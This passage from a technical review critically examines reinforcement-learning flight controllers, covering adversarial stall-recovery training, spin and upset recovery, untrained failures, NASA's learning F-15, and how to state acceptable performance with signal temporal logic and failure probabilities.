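| Random | 0.68 / 10.47 | 18% / 75% | 90% / 91% | 1,540 / 1,391 ft |
| Steadily decreasing | 35.16 / 10.15 | 16% / 77% | 0% / 93% | 1,551 / 1,410 ft |
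| Steadily increasing | 35.84 / 10.45 | 16% / 79% | 0% / 91% | 1,531 / 1,385 ft |

Training with the Gremlin helped most when the angle-of-attack reading steadily decreased, which makes a stalled aircraft look increasingly safe. In an example flight, the Angel trained alone recovered from the first stall and then fell into another. A steadily increasing reading was just as harmful. This is harder to explain, because an exaggerated angle of attack should prompt a controller to lower the nose.

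With a healthy sensor, the Angel trained with the Gremlin stayed above 15 degrees about 19 times longer than the one trained without it. It was much better at returning to its altitude, but the FAA tells pilots to attend to altitude only after restoring a safe speed and angle of attack. By that standard, adversarial training made recovery worse when the sensor worked. The average reward hardly changed, from 277.5 to 272.3, so comparing rewards alone would not reveal the worse recovery.

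For the Angel trained with the Gremlin, the results in the first and last rows are almost the same. A policy that had learned to make little use of the angle-of-attack reading would produce such results, since this would limit both the harm from false readings and the benefit of true ones. Koopman and Zammit-Mangion suggest that the Angel inferred its situation from the other measurements. If so, it was slow to do so or slow to respond, because 10 seconds is a long time to remain stalled.

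### Did the two Angels have equal training?

Koopman and Zammit-Mangion do not state that the two Angels had the same total amount of training. The Gremlin began with an Angel that already had 80 steps of practice, so extra training could account for some of the improvement. Extra training is a plausible explanation for the better return to altitude with a healthy sensor, because in that case there was no false reading to resist.

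The study also lacks an Angel trained with random sensor errors. The Angel that trained alone never trained with a faulty sensor, so the results cannot separate the benefit of an adversary from the benefit of any practice with false readings. A fairer experiment would train three copies of the 80-step Angel for the same number of further steps, one with the Gremlin, one with random errors and one with a healthy sensor.

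*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* compares training against an adversary with training against random errors, though for path-following by a small uncrewed aircraft rather than stall recovery. Some policies trained against an adversary that changed the aircraft's aerodynamic coefficients within limits taken from flight data, and others trained against random changes within the same limits. The researchers trained four policies of each kind for each length of training and flew each policy 1,000 times. The adversary in these tests had been trained against a different controller, so no policy had practised against it.

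| Training | Iterations | Average distance from path | Average of the largest distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Random changes | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

After 500 iterations, all four adversarial policies followed the path more closely than any of the four trained for as long on random changes. After only 100, adversarial training had looked worse. The extra 400 iterations gave the policies trained on random changes smoother commands but no better accuracy. These results support the idea behind the Gremlin. But because the length of training can reverse the result, the missing information about the two Angels is more important.

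In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained drone controllers to withstand attacks on their sensors, such as fake GPS signals. During training, a teacher network used information that a real drone would lack to form a compact description of the drone's true state. A student network then learned to reproduce that description from past sensor readings alone. This method takes fewer resources than training through repeated rounds against an adversary.

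### An untrained shift in the centre of gravity

The stall tests with a false reading repeated a kind of fault that the Gremlin had used in training. Koopman and Zammit-Mangion also tested a change that neither agent could make in training. They moved the aircraft's centre of gravity 50 inches (about 1.3 metres) forwards or backwards, with the angle-of-attack sensor working correctly. Moving the centre of gravity backwards makes the aircraft less stable in pitch and delays recovery from a stall. The table combines the results for both directions, with the aircraft at 62 tonnes.

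| Altitude | Seconds above 15 degrees | Reached altitude | Reached airspeed | Greatest altitude loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 ft | 3.35 | 30% | 100% | 838 ft |
| 25,000 ft | 6.79 | 35% | 100% | 1,048 ft |
| 30,000 ft | 7.74 | 61% | 100% | 1,301 ft |
| 32,000 ft | 13.93 | 51% | 47% | 1,090 ft |

The Angel reached its target airspeed in every test up to 30,000 feet but in fewer than half at 32,000. It returned to its altitude in 44 percent of tests on average, compared with 82 percent in the earlier tests with a healthy sensor. But on average it spent less time above 15 degrees than in those tests and lost less height. The earlier tests used weights from 60 to 70 tonnes, so part of the difference may come from the lighter aircraft.

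Koopman and Zammit-Mangion conclude that their training method gave the Angel enough understanding to handle conditions it had not been trained on. The results show some ability to cope with a changed aircraft, but they do not show that the Gremlin was responsible, because the table has no results for the Angel trained alone. Averaging the two directions also hides how much worse the Angel did with the backward shift. In an example flight at 30,000 feet, that shift caused an initial oscillation and a poorer return to altitude.

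The Angel had no aileron or rudder control in any of these tests, so it could not level its wings or stop a yaw. The study therefore covers only the pitch and thrust parts of a stall recovery.

### Recovering an F-18 from a spin

Sayyed and colleagues started their simulated aircraft in a spin. They used a model of the F-18 HARV, a fighter adapted for research at high angles of attack. The aircraft began at an angle of attack of 71 degrees, falling almost straight down at 208 feet a second and turning about once every four seconds. They let it spin for 30 seconds before the policy took control of the elevator, ailerons and rudder. The throttle stayed fixed.

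The reward followed the same order as a pilot's spin recovery. While the aircraft rotated faster than about 10 degrees a second, the main part was

*r* = −(*p*² + *q*² + *r*yaw²) − 0.3 ( |*pq*| + |*q r*yaw| + |*p r*yaw| ),

where *r*yaw is the yaw rate. The products penalise combinations of rotation that can transfer motion from one axis to another. Once the rotation had slowed, the reward favoured an angle of attack close to a target of about 17 degrees, with bonuses for bringing the angle of attack, sideslip and bank within 1 degree of their targets.

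Another term rewarded the policy for progress at each step. With the same discount factor and step rate as Dally and van Kampen's controller, a bonus received five seconds later counts for less than 1 percent of an immediate one. Without some reward along the way, a policy in a spin would get little reinforcement for starting a recovery that takes many seconds.

Training lasted 6,000 episodes of up to 200 seconds each, or as much as 333 hours of simulated flight. The trained policy stopped the rotation and brought the angle of attack, sideslip and bank to their targets. The recovery began at about 8,500 feet and used roughly 4,000 feet of altitude. Neither the reward nor the policy's inputs included altitude, so training did not directly reward saving height, and the policy had no information about how close the ground was.

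The policy also moved the control surfaces rapidly back and forth. Sayyed and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a penalty for changing commands, and expect that adding one could stop the rapid movement. Their model limited how far the surfaces could move, but real actuators also have a maximum speed. In Neumark's tests on the simulated Citation, the elevator's speed limit was enough to make a conventional controller unstable.

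Their baseline was sliding mode control, a conventional method that combines a tracking error *e*, its rate of change and its accumulated total into a single quantity,

*s* = d*e*/d*t* + λ₁*e* + λ₂ ∫ *e* d*t*.

The controller pushes *s* towards zero, where the constants λ₁ and λ₂ make the error decay. Sayyed and colleagues consider their policy faster but show the comparison only in plots from one starting state. They also claim that the policy generalises to upsets it was not trained on, but the plotted recoveries do not test this.

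Two of the three researchers, Sayyed and Sinha, followed up with *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026), which compared a learned policy, a sliding mode controller and a combination of the two. They trained the policy for 120 million steps with variations in mass, aerodynamics and wind. In a spin, the policy alone reached the target angle of attack first, the combination was almost as fast, and sliding mode control took about 8 to 10 seconds longer. An aircraft that kept falling at its initial speed would lose roughly 2,000 feet in that extra time. The combined controller removed most of the policy's rapid control movements.

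Sayyed and Sinha then tested the combined controller from 1,000 random starting states. At least half of the flights were close to their targets well before 10 seconds, and the final angle of attack was generally within half a degree of the target. The table compares the starting ranges with the spin in the earlier study.

| Quantity | Spin in the earlier study | Range of the random starts |
|---|---|---|
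| Airspeed | 208 ft/s | 100 to 1,500 ft/s |
| Angle of attack | 71° | −10° to 60° |
| Sideslip | 2° | −15° to 15° |
| Roll rate | −35°/s | −120°/s to 120°/s |
| Pitch rate | 10°/s | −60°/s to 60°/s |
| Yaw rate | −84°/s | −30°/s to 30°/s |

The spin is outside the ranges for both angle of attack and yaw rate, the two quantities that matter most in a spin. The 1,000 flights therefore test recovery from milder upsets. The ranges also allow combinations that no F-18 could survive. Near sea level, at 1,500 feet a second and an angle of attack of 60 degrees, the lift would be roughly 30 times the aircraft's weight. These combinations arise because each quantity is drawn separately. Describing an operational design domain by separate ranges creates the same problem.

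Sayyed and Sinha trained the policy only once, so it is unclear how often the same method would produce an equally good one. Their proof that the combined controller is stable requires its sliding mode part to be strong enough to overcome the policy's errors and any disturbance. But they switch that part off when the tracking errors are small, and the condition cannot hold while it is off. They also assume that the control surfaces can produce the correction the controller commands, an assumption that is weakest in a flat spin.

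### A recovery system for a jet trainer

Demir and colleagues at Turkish Aerospace trained a policy for a recovery system that a disoriented pilot can switch on to return the aircraft to level flight. They used the company's flight model of its Hürjet jet trainer. The policy commanded the elevator and ailerons, and they chose starting states meant to cover every possible upset.

Their first reward depended on two errors, the bank angle and the flight path angle (the angle at which the aircraft is climbing or descending). For each error *e*, the policy earned

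1 / (1 + |*e*| / *k*),

where *k* sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. The flight path counted for three times as much as the bank. The trained policy made its commands oscillate, so Demir and colleagues added a penalty for changing them quickly.

They then tried sequential rewards, in which the reward for correcting one angle depended on progress with the other. They wanted the policy to correct the flight path and then the bank, or the reverse. Neither order produced an acceptable policy, even after an automated search for better training settings. The policies could not level the flight path without also levelling the wings.

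The earlier policies often exposed the pilot to negative g, in which the body presses up against the straps. Demir and colleagues began ending a training flight whenever the force went below −2 g. With this limit, the new policy learned to respond to a steep climb by rolling the aircraft partly or fully upside down, pulling the nose towards the horizon and then rolling upright. Pulling while inverted turns the flight path downwards with positive g, whereas pushing the nose down while upright produces negative g.

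It is unclear how much sequential rewards contributed to this version. Demir and colleagues write that the bank reward depended on the flight path, but also conclude that sequential rewards brought no improvement and recommend the simpler reward with the g limit.

They report two tests against a conventional recovery controller. Both began in a climb, and the table gives approximate times to reach level.

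| Starting state | Angle | Learned policy | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banked 100 degrees, climbing at 45 degrees | Bank | 6 s | 8 s |
| | Flight path | 8 s | Not fully level |
| Banked 30 degrees, climbing at 60 degrees | Bank | 8 s | 12 s |
| | Flight path | 10 s | Not fully level |

In the first test, the conventional controller also exposed the pilot to negative g, but the learned policy did not. Company experts compared the two systems over the whole range of upsets and preferred the policy's recovery times. Demir and colleagues give no success rate for that wider evaluation. The comparison also depends on how well the company's engineers had tuned the conventional controller, which left the flight path uncorrected in both published tests.

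They include stalls and spins in the problem they aim to solve, but show no results for either. Their policy cannot control the throttle or rudder, which pilots use in the first and third steps of PARE. The company's experts advised that elevator and ailerons should be enough for the recovery task. That may be true for an aircraft pointing the wrong way with plenty of airspeed, but it is doubtful for a spin.

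The inverted manoeuvre also needs a margin above the stall. Pulling increases the angle of attack, and in a 60-degree climb gravity alone reduces airspeed by more than 16 knots every second. Bank, flight path and g-force don't show how close the wing is to stalling. A fuller test would record the smallest stall margin during the manoeuvre and start some flights at low airspeed.

### Where the aerodynamic model runs out

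All these results depend on how well a simulator represents airflow that has separated from the wing. Below the stall, engineers can often extend a model a little beyond their measurements by assuming that forces change roughly in proportion to the angle of attack. The FAA warns that this assumption fails at or past a full stall, where the aircraft's motion can become nonlinear or unstable. Engineers need many more test points to check the model there.

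Until the FAA required airline pilots to practise full stalls, most of their simulator training stopped near the first stall warning. Since March 2019, a simulator has needed an additional evaluation before an FAA-approved programme can use it for full-stall training. The FAA expects that future stall models may include some randomness, because no two real stalls are alike. A policy trained on the same simulated stall every time may learn a recovery that depends on that stall's exact timing.

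The A320 model did not cover aerodynamics at angles of attack above 30 degrees, so Koopman and Zammit-Mangion ended every training flight that exceeded that angle. They excluded spins because of the simulator's limitations. As with the limits planned for Have Leash, the Angel could learn to stay below 30 degrees but got no practice at recovering from a deeper stall. The Gremlin could not provide that practice either, because a stronger adversary would only have ended more flights.

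The F-18 model extends much further, with data for angles of attack from −15 to 90 degrees. This range includes the 71 degrees of the simulated spin, but the model may still be inaccurate there. At each angle of attack, it assumes that the effects of rotation grow in proportion to the rotation rate. It also gives only one set of coefficients for each angle. Sayyed and Sinha mention hysteresis, in which the forces at a given angle depend on whether the wing is entering or leaving a stall, but their equations have no term for it, even though recovery means leaving a stall.

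Domain randomisation, which Sayyed and Sinha used, cannot add a physical effect that the equations lack. An adversary that changes the coefficients has the same limitation, and may also push the aircraft towards states where the model is least reliable.

The FAA asks for full-stall simulators to be compared with measured data and assessed by a pilot who has experience of stalling the real aircraft. A simulator for training policies needs at least as much checking. A pilot practises a few stalls and may notice if one feels wrong, whereas a policy can fly thousands with nothing to compare them to, and will exploit an error in the model if doing so earns more reward.

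## Failures that training left out

Engineers can train a controller only on failures that someone has thought of and can model. If an aircraft in service suffers some other failure, the controller may be able to handle it in one of three ways. A fixed policy may be robust enough to work anyway. A system with several prepared responses may have one, or a mixture, that works well enough. Or the controller may keep learning in flight.

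### Six failures after healthy training

Dally and van Kampen simulated six failures on the Citation, including the jammed rudder, with a frozen policy trained only on the healthy aircraft. All the training flights began at 2,000 metres and 90 metres a second.

| Failure | Change in the simulator | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed rudder | Stuck at −15 degrees | Bank error of about 15 degrees and pitch error of about 5 |
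| Weak ailerons | 70 percent less effective | Bank tracked almost as before, with aileron deflections more than doubled |
| Restricted elevator | Range cut from about −20 to 15 degrees to ±2.5 degrees | Targets well tracked, but maximum pitch rate about halved |
| Partial loss of the horizontal tail | Elevator effect and pitch damping cut by 70 percent | Elevator deflection quadrupled, with large pitch and altitude errors |
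| Icing | Maximum lift cut by 30 percent, and more drag | Altitude error of 20 metres and 13 percent loss of airspeed |
| Shifted cargo | Centre of gravity 0.25 metres further back | Constant pitch error and a large altitude error in descent |

The aircraft stayed stable in all six cases. Dally and van Kampen's best-known figure, a tracking error of 2.64 percent, describes the undamaged aircraft. It is the average

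*E* = ⅓ Σ ( mean |*eⱼ*| / *rangeⱼ* ),

taken over altitude, bank and sideslip, where each range is the span of the target values. The sideslip target is always zero, so they used an acceptable range of 10 degrees for it. They do not give *E* for the failures, which makes it hard to compare the damaged aircraft with the healthy one in a single number.

In the master's thesis behind this work, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Dally (2021) calls the failures "unforeseen". They were new to the policy, but an engineer had to choose each one and write it into the simulator. The tests therefore show how the policy copes with failures that it wasn't trained on but that people can already imagine and model.

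### Why healthy training covered so much

The policy can compensate for weakened ailerons partly because it commands a change in deflection, Δ*u*, which the controller adds to the current deflection *u*. Ailerons with 30 percent of their normal effect need about 3.3 times the deflection to produce the same roll. The policy can supply the extra deflection without recognising the fault, because the bank error shrinks more slowly than usual and the policy keeps adding deflection for longer.

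If the policy responded only to the error, it would keep adding deflection until the error disappeared. But its inputs also include the current deflection, and in training an unusual deflection usually accompanied an unusual manoeuvre. A simplified policy of this kind is

Δ*u* = *ke* − *c*(*u* − *u*₀),

where *e* is the error, *u*₀ is the normal deflection, and *k* and *c* are constants. The deflection stops changing when *e* = (*c*/*k*)(*u* − *u*₀). If a fault requires a deflection 10 degrees from normal and *c*/*k* is 0.2, the aircraft settles with an error of 2 degrees. This would account for the constant errors after the rudder jam and the cargo shift. Dally and van Kampen give a similar explanation for the cargo shift. The policy receives the pitch error but not the pitch angle, and it has probably come to associate a downward elevator with steep dives.

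The outer network then compensated for some of the inner network's remaining error. After the rudder jammed, the outer network kept raising the target pitch angle until the aircraft climbed as commanded, despite the 5-degree pitch error. No network compensated for the bank error in this way, because the bank target came from outside the controller.

Dally and van Kampen mainly credit the training algorithm, soft actor-critic, and the ability of deep networks to generalise. The algorithm maximises

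E[ Σ γᵗ ( *rₜ* + η*Hₜ* ) ],

where *H* measures how random the policy's actions are and η sets how much that randomness is worth. The policy therefore earns more by keeping several good responses available than by settling early on one. Random commands also push the aircraft into states that a steadier policy would seldom reach. In addition, every flight began out of balance with the controls at zero, so the policy practised recovering from a poor starting point. The quadcopter motor study suggested a similar reason for the success of its healthy training. However, Dally and van Kampen did not train a less random policy for comparison, so the contribution of the algorithm remains uncertain.

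Tests on the healthy aircraft also suggest that the policy tolerates changes in control effect. Its error stayed between 1.95 and 3.16 percent at speeds of 90 and 140 metres a second and altitudes of 2,000 and 5,000 metres. Across these conditions, the force from a given deflection ranged from about 0.7 to 2.4 times its value at the start of training. The weak ailerons, at 0.3 times, were well below that range.

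All six failures left the direction of the correct response unchanged. Raising the elevator still raised the nose, even if it took more elevator than before. If a fault reversed a control, the policy's persistence would be dangerous, because each added deflection would increase the error. A full stall can have the same effect. The icing test did not reach a full stall because the policy kept upward elevator deflection within 4 degrees, probably to avoid stalling, according to Dally and van Kampen.

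They also tried retraining the inner network on each failure, and concluded that this made performance worse or no better in five of the six cases. That count depends on which errors matter most. With the shifted cargo, retraining removed most of the pitch error but left the aircraft prone to sudden pitch-ups. With the restricted elevator, the retrained controller's altitude error was twice that of the healthy aircraft, but this controller had to start its climb with the failure already present, while the original policy had started climbing before the elevator failed.

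Training was unreliable even without failures. Only 26 percent of 27 training runs produced a controller with an error below 5 percent, and Dally and van Kampen repeated training until they had a satisfactory one. They show one flight for each failure. Another controller that scored equally well on the healthy aircraft might handle the jammed rudder much worse. An engineer who wants to rely on this kind of robustness would have to test the exact weights the aircraft will use.

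### Choosing among prepared controllers

Instead of relying on one policy, engineers can prepare a separate controller for each failure they know about. Sohège (2021), in *Autonomous system control in unknown operating conditions*, divides an aircraft's possible conditions into a known set, for which engineers can tune controllers in advance, and an unknown set, for which they cannot. A supervisor combines the prepared controllers' commands *aᵢ* into

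*a* = Σ φ*ᵢaᵢ*, with every φ*ᵢ* at least 0 and Σ φ*ᵢ* = 1.

A switching supervisor gives one controller a weight of 1 and the rest 0, while a blending supervisor can use any weights that add up to 1.

Switching works well if the supervisor identifies the condition correctly, but choosing the wrong controller can make the flight fail. Sohège tuned a high-gain and a low-gain controller for a simulated quadcopter. When one rotor lost 20 percent of its power, only the high-gain controller kept the quadcopter within a metre of its path. With heavy noise in the attitude readings, the high-gain controller failed because it reacted strongly to false motion, while the low-gain one completed the flight. No controller matches a fault outside the known set, so if the supervisor must pick one, its choice is effectively a guess.

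Blending produces responses that none of the controllers has individually, but only within limits. The high-gain controller multiplied the attitude error by 24,000 and its rate of change by 12,000, in the simulator's units. The low-gain controller used 4,000 and 1,500. If φ is the weight on the high-gain controller, the blend has gains of

4,000 + 20,000φ and 1,500 + 10,500φ.

An equal mixture has a gain of 14,000 on the error and 6,750 on its rate of change. No mixture can combine a gain of 14,000 on the error with 10,000 on its rate of change, or exceed 24,000 on the error. Sohège argues that the system can stabilise the aircraft after a fault if the gains of the best controller for that fault lie within the convex hull of the prepared controllers' gains. With two controllers, that hull is the line between them. Adding controllers enlarges it, but engineers cannot check whether the best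 controller for an unknown fault lies inside, because they do not know what gains that controller would have.

Sohège's simplest method for handling an unidentified fault is to draw the weights at random and keep redrawing them. In one test, a rotor lost 9 percent of its effectiveness 15 seconds into the flight. The random blend strayed from the path about 30 percent further than an ideal controller that responded at once. The ideal controller did about as well as the random blend when its response was delayed by half a second, and it crashed when the delay was two seconds. The result shows the value of acting before a diagnosis is complete, but it is weaker evidence about unknown faults because the example included a prepared controller for a fault in each rotor.

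A later experiment more directly compares disturbances included in training with those left out. Sohège trained a network to adjust the range from which the supervisor draws its random weights. Training included noise in the attitude readings and brief 10 percent losses of rotor effectiveness, but no wind or errors in position. The table gives the distance from the path in metres, summed over 600 time steps and averaged over ten flights.

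| Disturbance | In training? | Trained blend | Random blend | Switching | Aggressive controller alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.98 | 48.79 | 48.79 | 48.79 |
| Occasional rotor losses with mild attitude noise | Yes | 50.88 | 55.71 | 56.20 | 59.31 |
| Frequent rotor losses | Yes | 50.60 | 57.98 | 65.38 | 60.77 |
| Attitude noise | Yes | 55.17 | 56.21 | 63.98 | 56.36 |
| Wind gusts | No | 52.07 | 53.42 | 53.72 | 51.67 |
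| Position noise | No | 57.91 | 58.39 | 57.67 | 57.15 |
| All four together | Partly | 55.85 | 55.66 | 56.89 | 60.49 |

Even without disturbances, the total error was about 49 metres, or 8 centimetres per step. The trained disturbances added an average of 7.8 metres with the random blend and 3.4 metres with the trained blend. In the last three rows, where some or all of the disturbance was new, the averages were 7.0 and 6.5 metres. Training therefore removed more than half of the extra error from familiar disturbances, but less than a tenth in those rows. In wind and position noise, the aggressive controller alone did slightly better than the trained blend.

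Sohège describes the trained blend as second best on all three tests with new disturbances, but it came third with position noise. With ten flights per test and no measure of spread, differences this small may be due to chance. Overall, the trained blend lost most of the benefit of preparation, but its performance did not collapse, partly because it could only mix two controllers that already flew the quadcopter adequately. Sohège also excluded faults severe enough to cause a catastrophic failure.

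Marquis and Farhood trained hypernetwork policies that receive a description of the fault. These policies kept their advantage on fault patterns that changed during flight and were excluded from training. This is useful evidence about new sequences of faults, but the description covers only stuck control surfaces, so it cannot represent ice or a damaged wing. The propeller-loss policy in *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* covers an even narrower range of faults.

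### NASA's learning F-15

A controller that learns in flight does not need a prepared response to each failure. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System is still the most complete test of this idea on a crewed aircraft, and NASA worked up to in-flight learning in stages.

The networks in the 1999 flights were trained on the ground to estimate quantities such as how strongly a control surface turns the aircraft. FlightGlobal reported that engineers had "pre-trained" them on the F-15's aerodynamic database. In 2003, another network updated these estimates during flight, but according to Emami and colleagues, the flight controls did not make full use of the results.

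From 2006, a network directly adjusted the commands. A conventional controller used a simple model of the healthy aircraft to calculate how to move the control surfaces. When the aircraft's motion differed from the desired motion, the network learned a correction and added it to the command, without needing to identify what had failed.

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests with a frozen left stabilator. The stabilators are the F-15's moving tail surfaces, which control both pitch and roll. With one frozen, a pitch command produced half the expected pitching moment, and pulling the stick produced more roll than pitch. Two test pilots then tried to hold a close formation with another aircraft, both with the network and without it.

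The network generally improved the pitch response but made the aircraft prone to roll oscillations, because the pilot's corrections fell out of step with the aircraft's motion. It did better against simulated damage. The project simulated the damage by moving the canards (small surfaces ahead of the wing) to make the aircraft less stable.

*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reports pilots' ratings for precise formation flying with the frozen stabilator. On the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst, the average rating worsened from 4 without learning to 5 with it. One pilot's rating went from 4 to 7. The team cautioned that it needed more ratings for a definitive result.

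Bosworth explains in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that the system was meant to make extreme failures more survivable. With the stabilator frozen, the pilots could still fly the aircraft in formation without help from the network. Learning therefore had less room to help than it would in a failure that the conventional controller could not handle, so the ratings are not a good guide to how many aircraft such a system might save.

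### How learning caused oscillations

The cause of the oscillations is visible in the learning rule. In simplified form, each weight *w* changed according to

d*w*/d*t* = −*G* ( *eb* + *L*|*e*|*w* ),

where *e* is the error that drives learning, *b* is one of the network's inputs, and *G* sets the speed of learning. The term with *L* pulls large weights back towards zero. The network multiplied each input by its weight and added up the results to get its correction.

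If the error alternates between +1 and −1 and *b* is unrelated to it, the product *eb* averages about zero and the weight hardly changes. But one input in the 2006 design included the conventional controller's error correction, which the controller calculated from the same error as *e*. If *b* = *ke*, then *eb* = *ke*², which has the same sign whether the error is positive or negative. An oscillation could therefore keep pushing the weight in one direction.

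Delays made this worse. Signals between the network and the flight computer took four to five 12.5-millisecond steps. When the pilot moved the stick, the delay alone produced an error, and the weight grew. The larger weight made the controller react more strongly, causing oscillations that made the weight grow faster. Burken and colleagues explain that the oscillations could continue after the pilot stopped giving commands.

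The designers had tried to prevent needless learning with dead zones, thresholds below which the network ignored an error. They set the thresholds at 120 percent of the errors seen on a healthy aircraft in the simulator. Some of these thresholds proved unsuitable for the damaged aircraft. In one formation flight, one part of the network did most of its roll learning within about two seconds of the failure. Later, while the pilot was struggling with oscillations, that part ignored most of its input.

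The design also came with a mathematical proof that the tracking error and the weights would stay within bounds. The proof ruled out runaway growth, but a steady oscillation can stay within bounds too, so it did not guarantee that a pilot would find the aircraft easy to fly.

After seeing the learning go wrong in flight and tracing the cause, the engineers redesigned the system. They removed the input that duplicated the error, used simpler dead zones, slowed the learning and made unused weights decay. Burken and colleagues report that the new system performed significantly better with control-surface failures than both the earlier network and the controller without learning.

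NASA retired the F-15 in January 2009. That year it began the Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control project, which looked for adaptive methods simple enough to verify for safety-critical use. Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh (2022), in *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems*, attribute the change to the earlier design's complexity and unpredictable behaviour in unexpected conditions.

### Testing a controller that changes

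The 2006 network had 23 weights across pitch, roll and yaw. Testing every combination of low, middle and high values would take 3²³ tests, or about 94 billion, for each flight condition. Many of those combinations would never occur, but it is hard to tell which ones, because the weights at any moment depend on the fault, the gusts and pilot movements since then, and the order in which they happened. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes had to fix the weights at their values from the end of one flight task to analyse the response in that task.

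Engineers can repeat a test on a frozen policy and expect the same behaviour from the same inputs and starting state, so the tests they have already done remain useful. They still cannot test it on a failure that nobody has listed. If a temporary fault clears, a frozen policy without memory responds to the healthy aircraft just as it did before takeoff. A controller that is still learning may keep correcting for the fault after it has gone, and the ground tests may not have covered its current weights.

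Controllers that keep learning in flight do not always respond better to failures. Dally and van Kampen compared their frozen policy with earlier controllers that adapted in simulated flight. The frozen policy handled a 70 percent loss of aileron effect about as well as one adaptive controller had handled a 50 percent loss. Another adaptive controller, flying a business jet with the rudder at the same angle, had bank errors of up to 50 degrees, compared with about 15 for the frozen policy. This comparison is rough because the business jet had also lost thrust on one side. When researchers extended in-flight reinforcement learning to more of a simulated aircraft's pitch and altitude control, 24 percent of attempts failed.

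The quadrotor policy in *MAVEN* and the 2025 transformer controller infer the vehicle's condition from its recent motion, which gives them some of the benefit of learning without any change to their weights. Their behaviour still depends on what happened earlier in the flight, so engineers have to test sequences of events as well as single conditions. Both learned from simulated flights, so they may misjudge the vehicle's condition if a fault affects its motion in an entirely new way.

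Work on learning during flight has also continued. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) uses learning to supplement the attitude control of an uncrewed aircraft. It cites van Kampen and colleagues, who flight-tested online reinforcement learning on an aircraft in the Citation's certification class.

Engineers can make a learning controller easier to test by limiting how much it may add to a conventional command and by providing a fallback controller. The limit also restricts which failures the learning controller can correct. Suppose a healthy aircraft needs 5 degrees of aileron for a turn, and the learned correction may add up to 5 more. The total of 10 degrees is enough if the ailerons keep at least half of their normal effect. With the 70 percent loss of aileron effect in the Citation tests, the same turn would need nearly 17 degrees.

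## What counts as acceptable performance in an unsafe condition

Dally and van Kampen's simulated Citation, flying with a jammed rudder, completed its climb about 15 degrees away from the commanded bank angle. A healthy aircraft would fail its tests with an error that large, but the error may be acceptable in an aircraft that has just lost its rudder, provided the controller can still turn towards a runway and land. Engineers need to choose the standard before they test, because afterwards it is tempting to pick one the controller has already met.

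### The order of goals

In an unsafe condition, a sensible order of priorities is to keep control of the aircraft, then leave the condition, then land or hand over to a pilot or another controller, and only then complete the mission. This order is a synthesis of the FAA's advice on stalls, which puts angle of attack ahead of altitude, and the plans for Have Leash, in which a wingman that loses the lead's position holds its course, loiters or returns to base.

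An aircraft can leave a stall within seconds and can often fly out of ice, but a jammed rudder stays jammed until landing, so the risk grows with flight time. A controller that loses control of the damaged aircraft twice in every 10,000 hours on average has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so if it lands within half an hour. If it first completes a three-hour mission, the chance is six times as high, even though it flies equally well throughout.

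Each goal needs its own measures.

| Goal | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Keep control | Highest angle of attack, load and rotation rate, and time spent beyond each limit |
| Leave the condition | Time to recover, altitude lost and height remaining above the ground |
| Land or hand over | Ability to turn both ways and hold a descent path, strain at touchdown, and warning time for the pilot |
| Complete the mission | Errors in altitude, heading and position |

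A single score can hide a serious failure, as the average reward in Koopman and Zammit-Mangion's tests hid the Angel's longer stalls.

### Stating a requirement in signal temporal logic

"Recover promptly without getting too low" leaves two decisions to whoever reads the test results. Signal temporal logic, a relative of the logic in Bernini and colleagues' quadcopter tests, makes such requirements exact. Its main operators are G, for "at every moment", and F, for "at some moment", each with a time window in seconds from the present. A requirement for stall recovery might be

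G[0, 60] ( α > 15° → F[0, 5] G[0, 10] (α < 12°) ) ∧ G[0, 60] ( *h* > 1,000 ft ),

where α is the angle of attack, *h* is the height above the ground, → means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". In words, whenever the angle of attack exceeds 15 degrees during the first minute, it must fall below 12 degrees within five seconds and stay there for ten. The aircraft must also stay more than 1,000 feet above the ground. The numbers are only illustrations.

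Without the inner G, a controller could pass by dipping below 12 degrees for an instant. The outer G ensures that a second stall 40 seconds later also counts. The Angel that trained alone stalled a second time when its sensor was wrong. The recording has to last 75 seconds because a stall at the end of the first minute can take another 15 seconds to judge.

The formula sets a minimum height above the ground instead of a maximum altitude loss, in keeping with the FAA's advice to examiners. Engineers should still record the altitude lost, because it determines how high a stall must begin for the controller to meet the requirement. A controller that needs 1,400 feet to recover can meet it only if the stall begins above 2,400 feet.

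The logic also gives a margin for each flight. G takes the smallest margin in its window, F takes the largest, and ∧ takes the smaller of the two sides. For "if A then B", the margin is the larger of B's margin and the amount by which A is false. Suppose a stalled aircraft settles at an angle of attack of 10 degrees after four seconds, and its lowest height is 1,100 feet. It passes the first part by 2 degrees and the second by 100 feet. To compare degrees with feet, an engineer can divide each margin by its limit, which gives 0.17 and 0.10. Height is the tighter constraint, so the overall margin is 0.10.

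Because the worst part sets the overall margin, accurate altitude control cannot make up for a long stall, although it can in a reward that adds its terms. However, the formula has no limit on load, so a controller could satisfy it by pushing the nose down hard enough to injure people on board. Demir and colleagues had a similar problem in training and solved it with a limit of −2 g.

### How many failures are acceptable

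Passing once is weak evidence, so the requirement also needs a probability. If a condition arises λ times per flight hour and the controller fails in a fraction *p* of encounters, accidents from this cause occur λ*p* times per hour, assuming that every failure leads to an accident. Suppose the condition arises 10⁻⁵ times per hour and its share of the accident budget is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Then

*p* ≤ 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴,

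so the controller may fail in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters.

The number of tests follows from the chance that a controller just at this limit would pass them all. With *n* independent trials the chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting it to 5 percent gives

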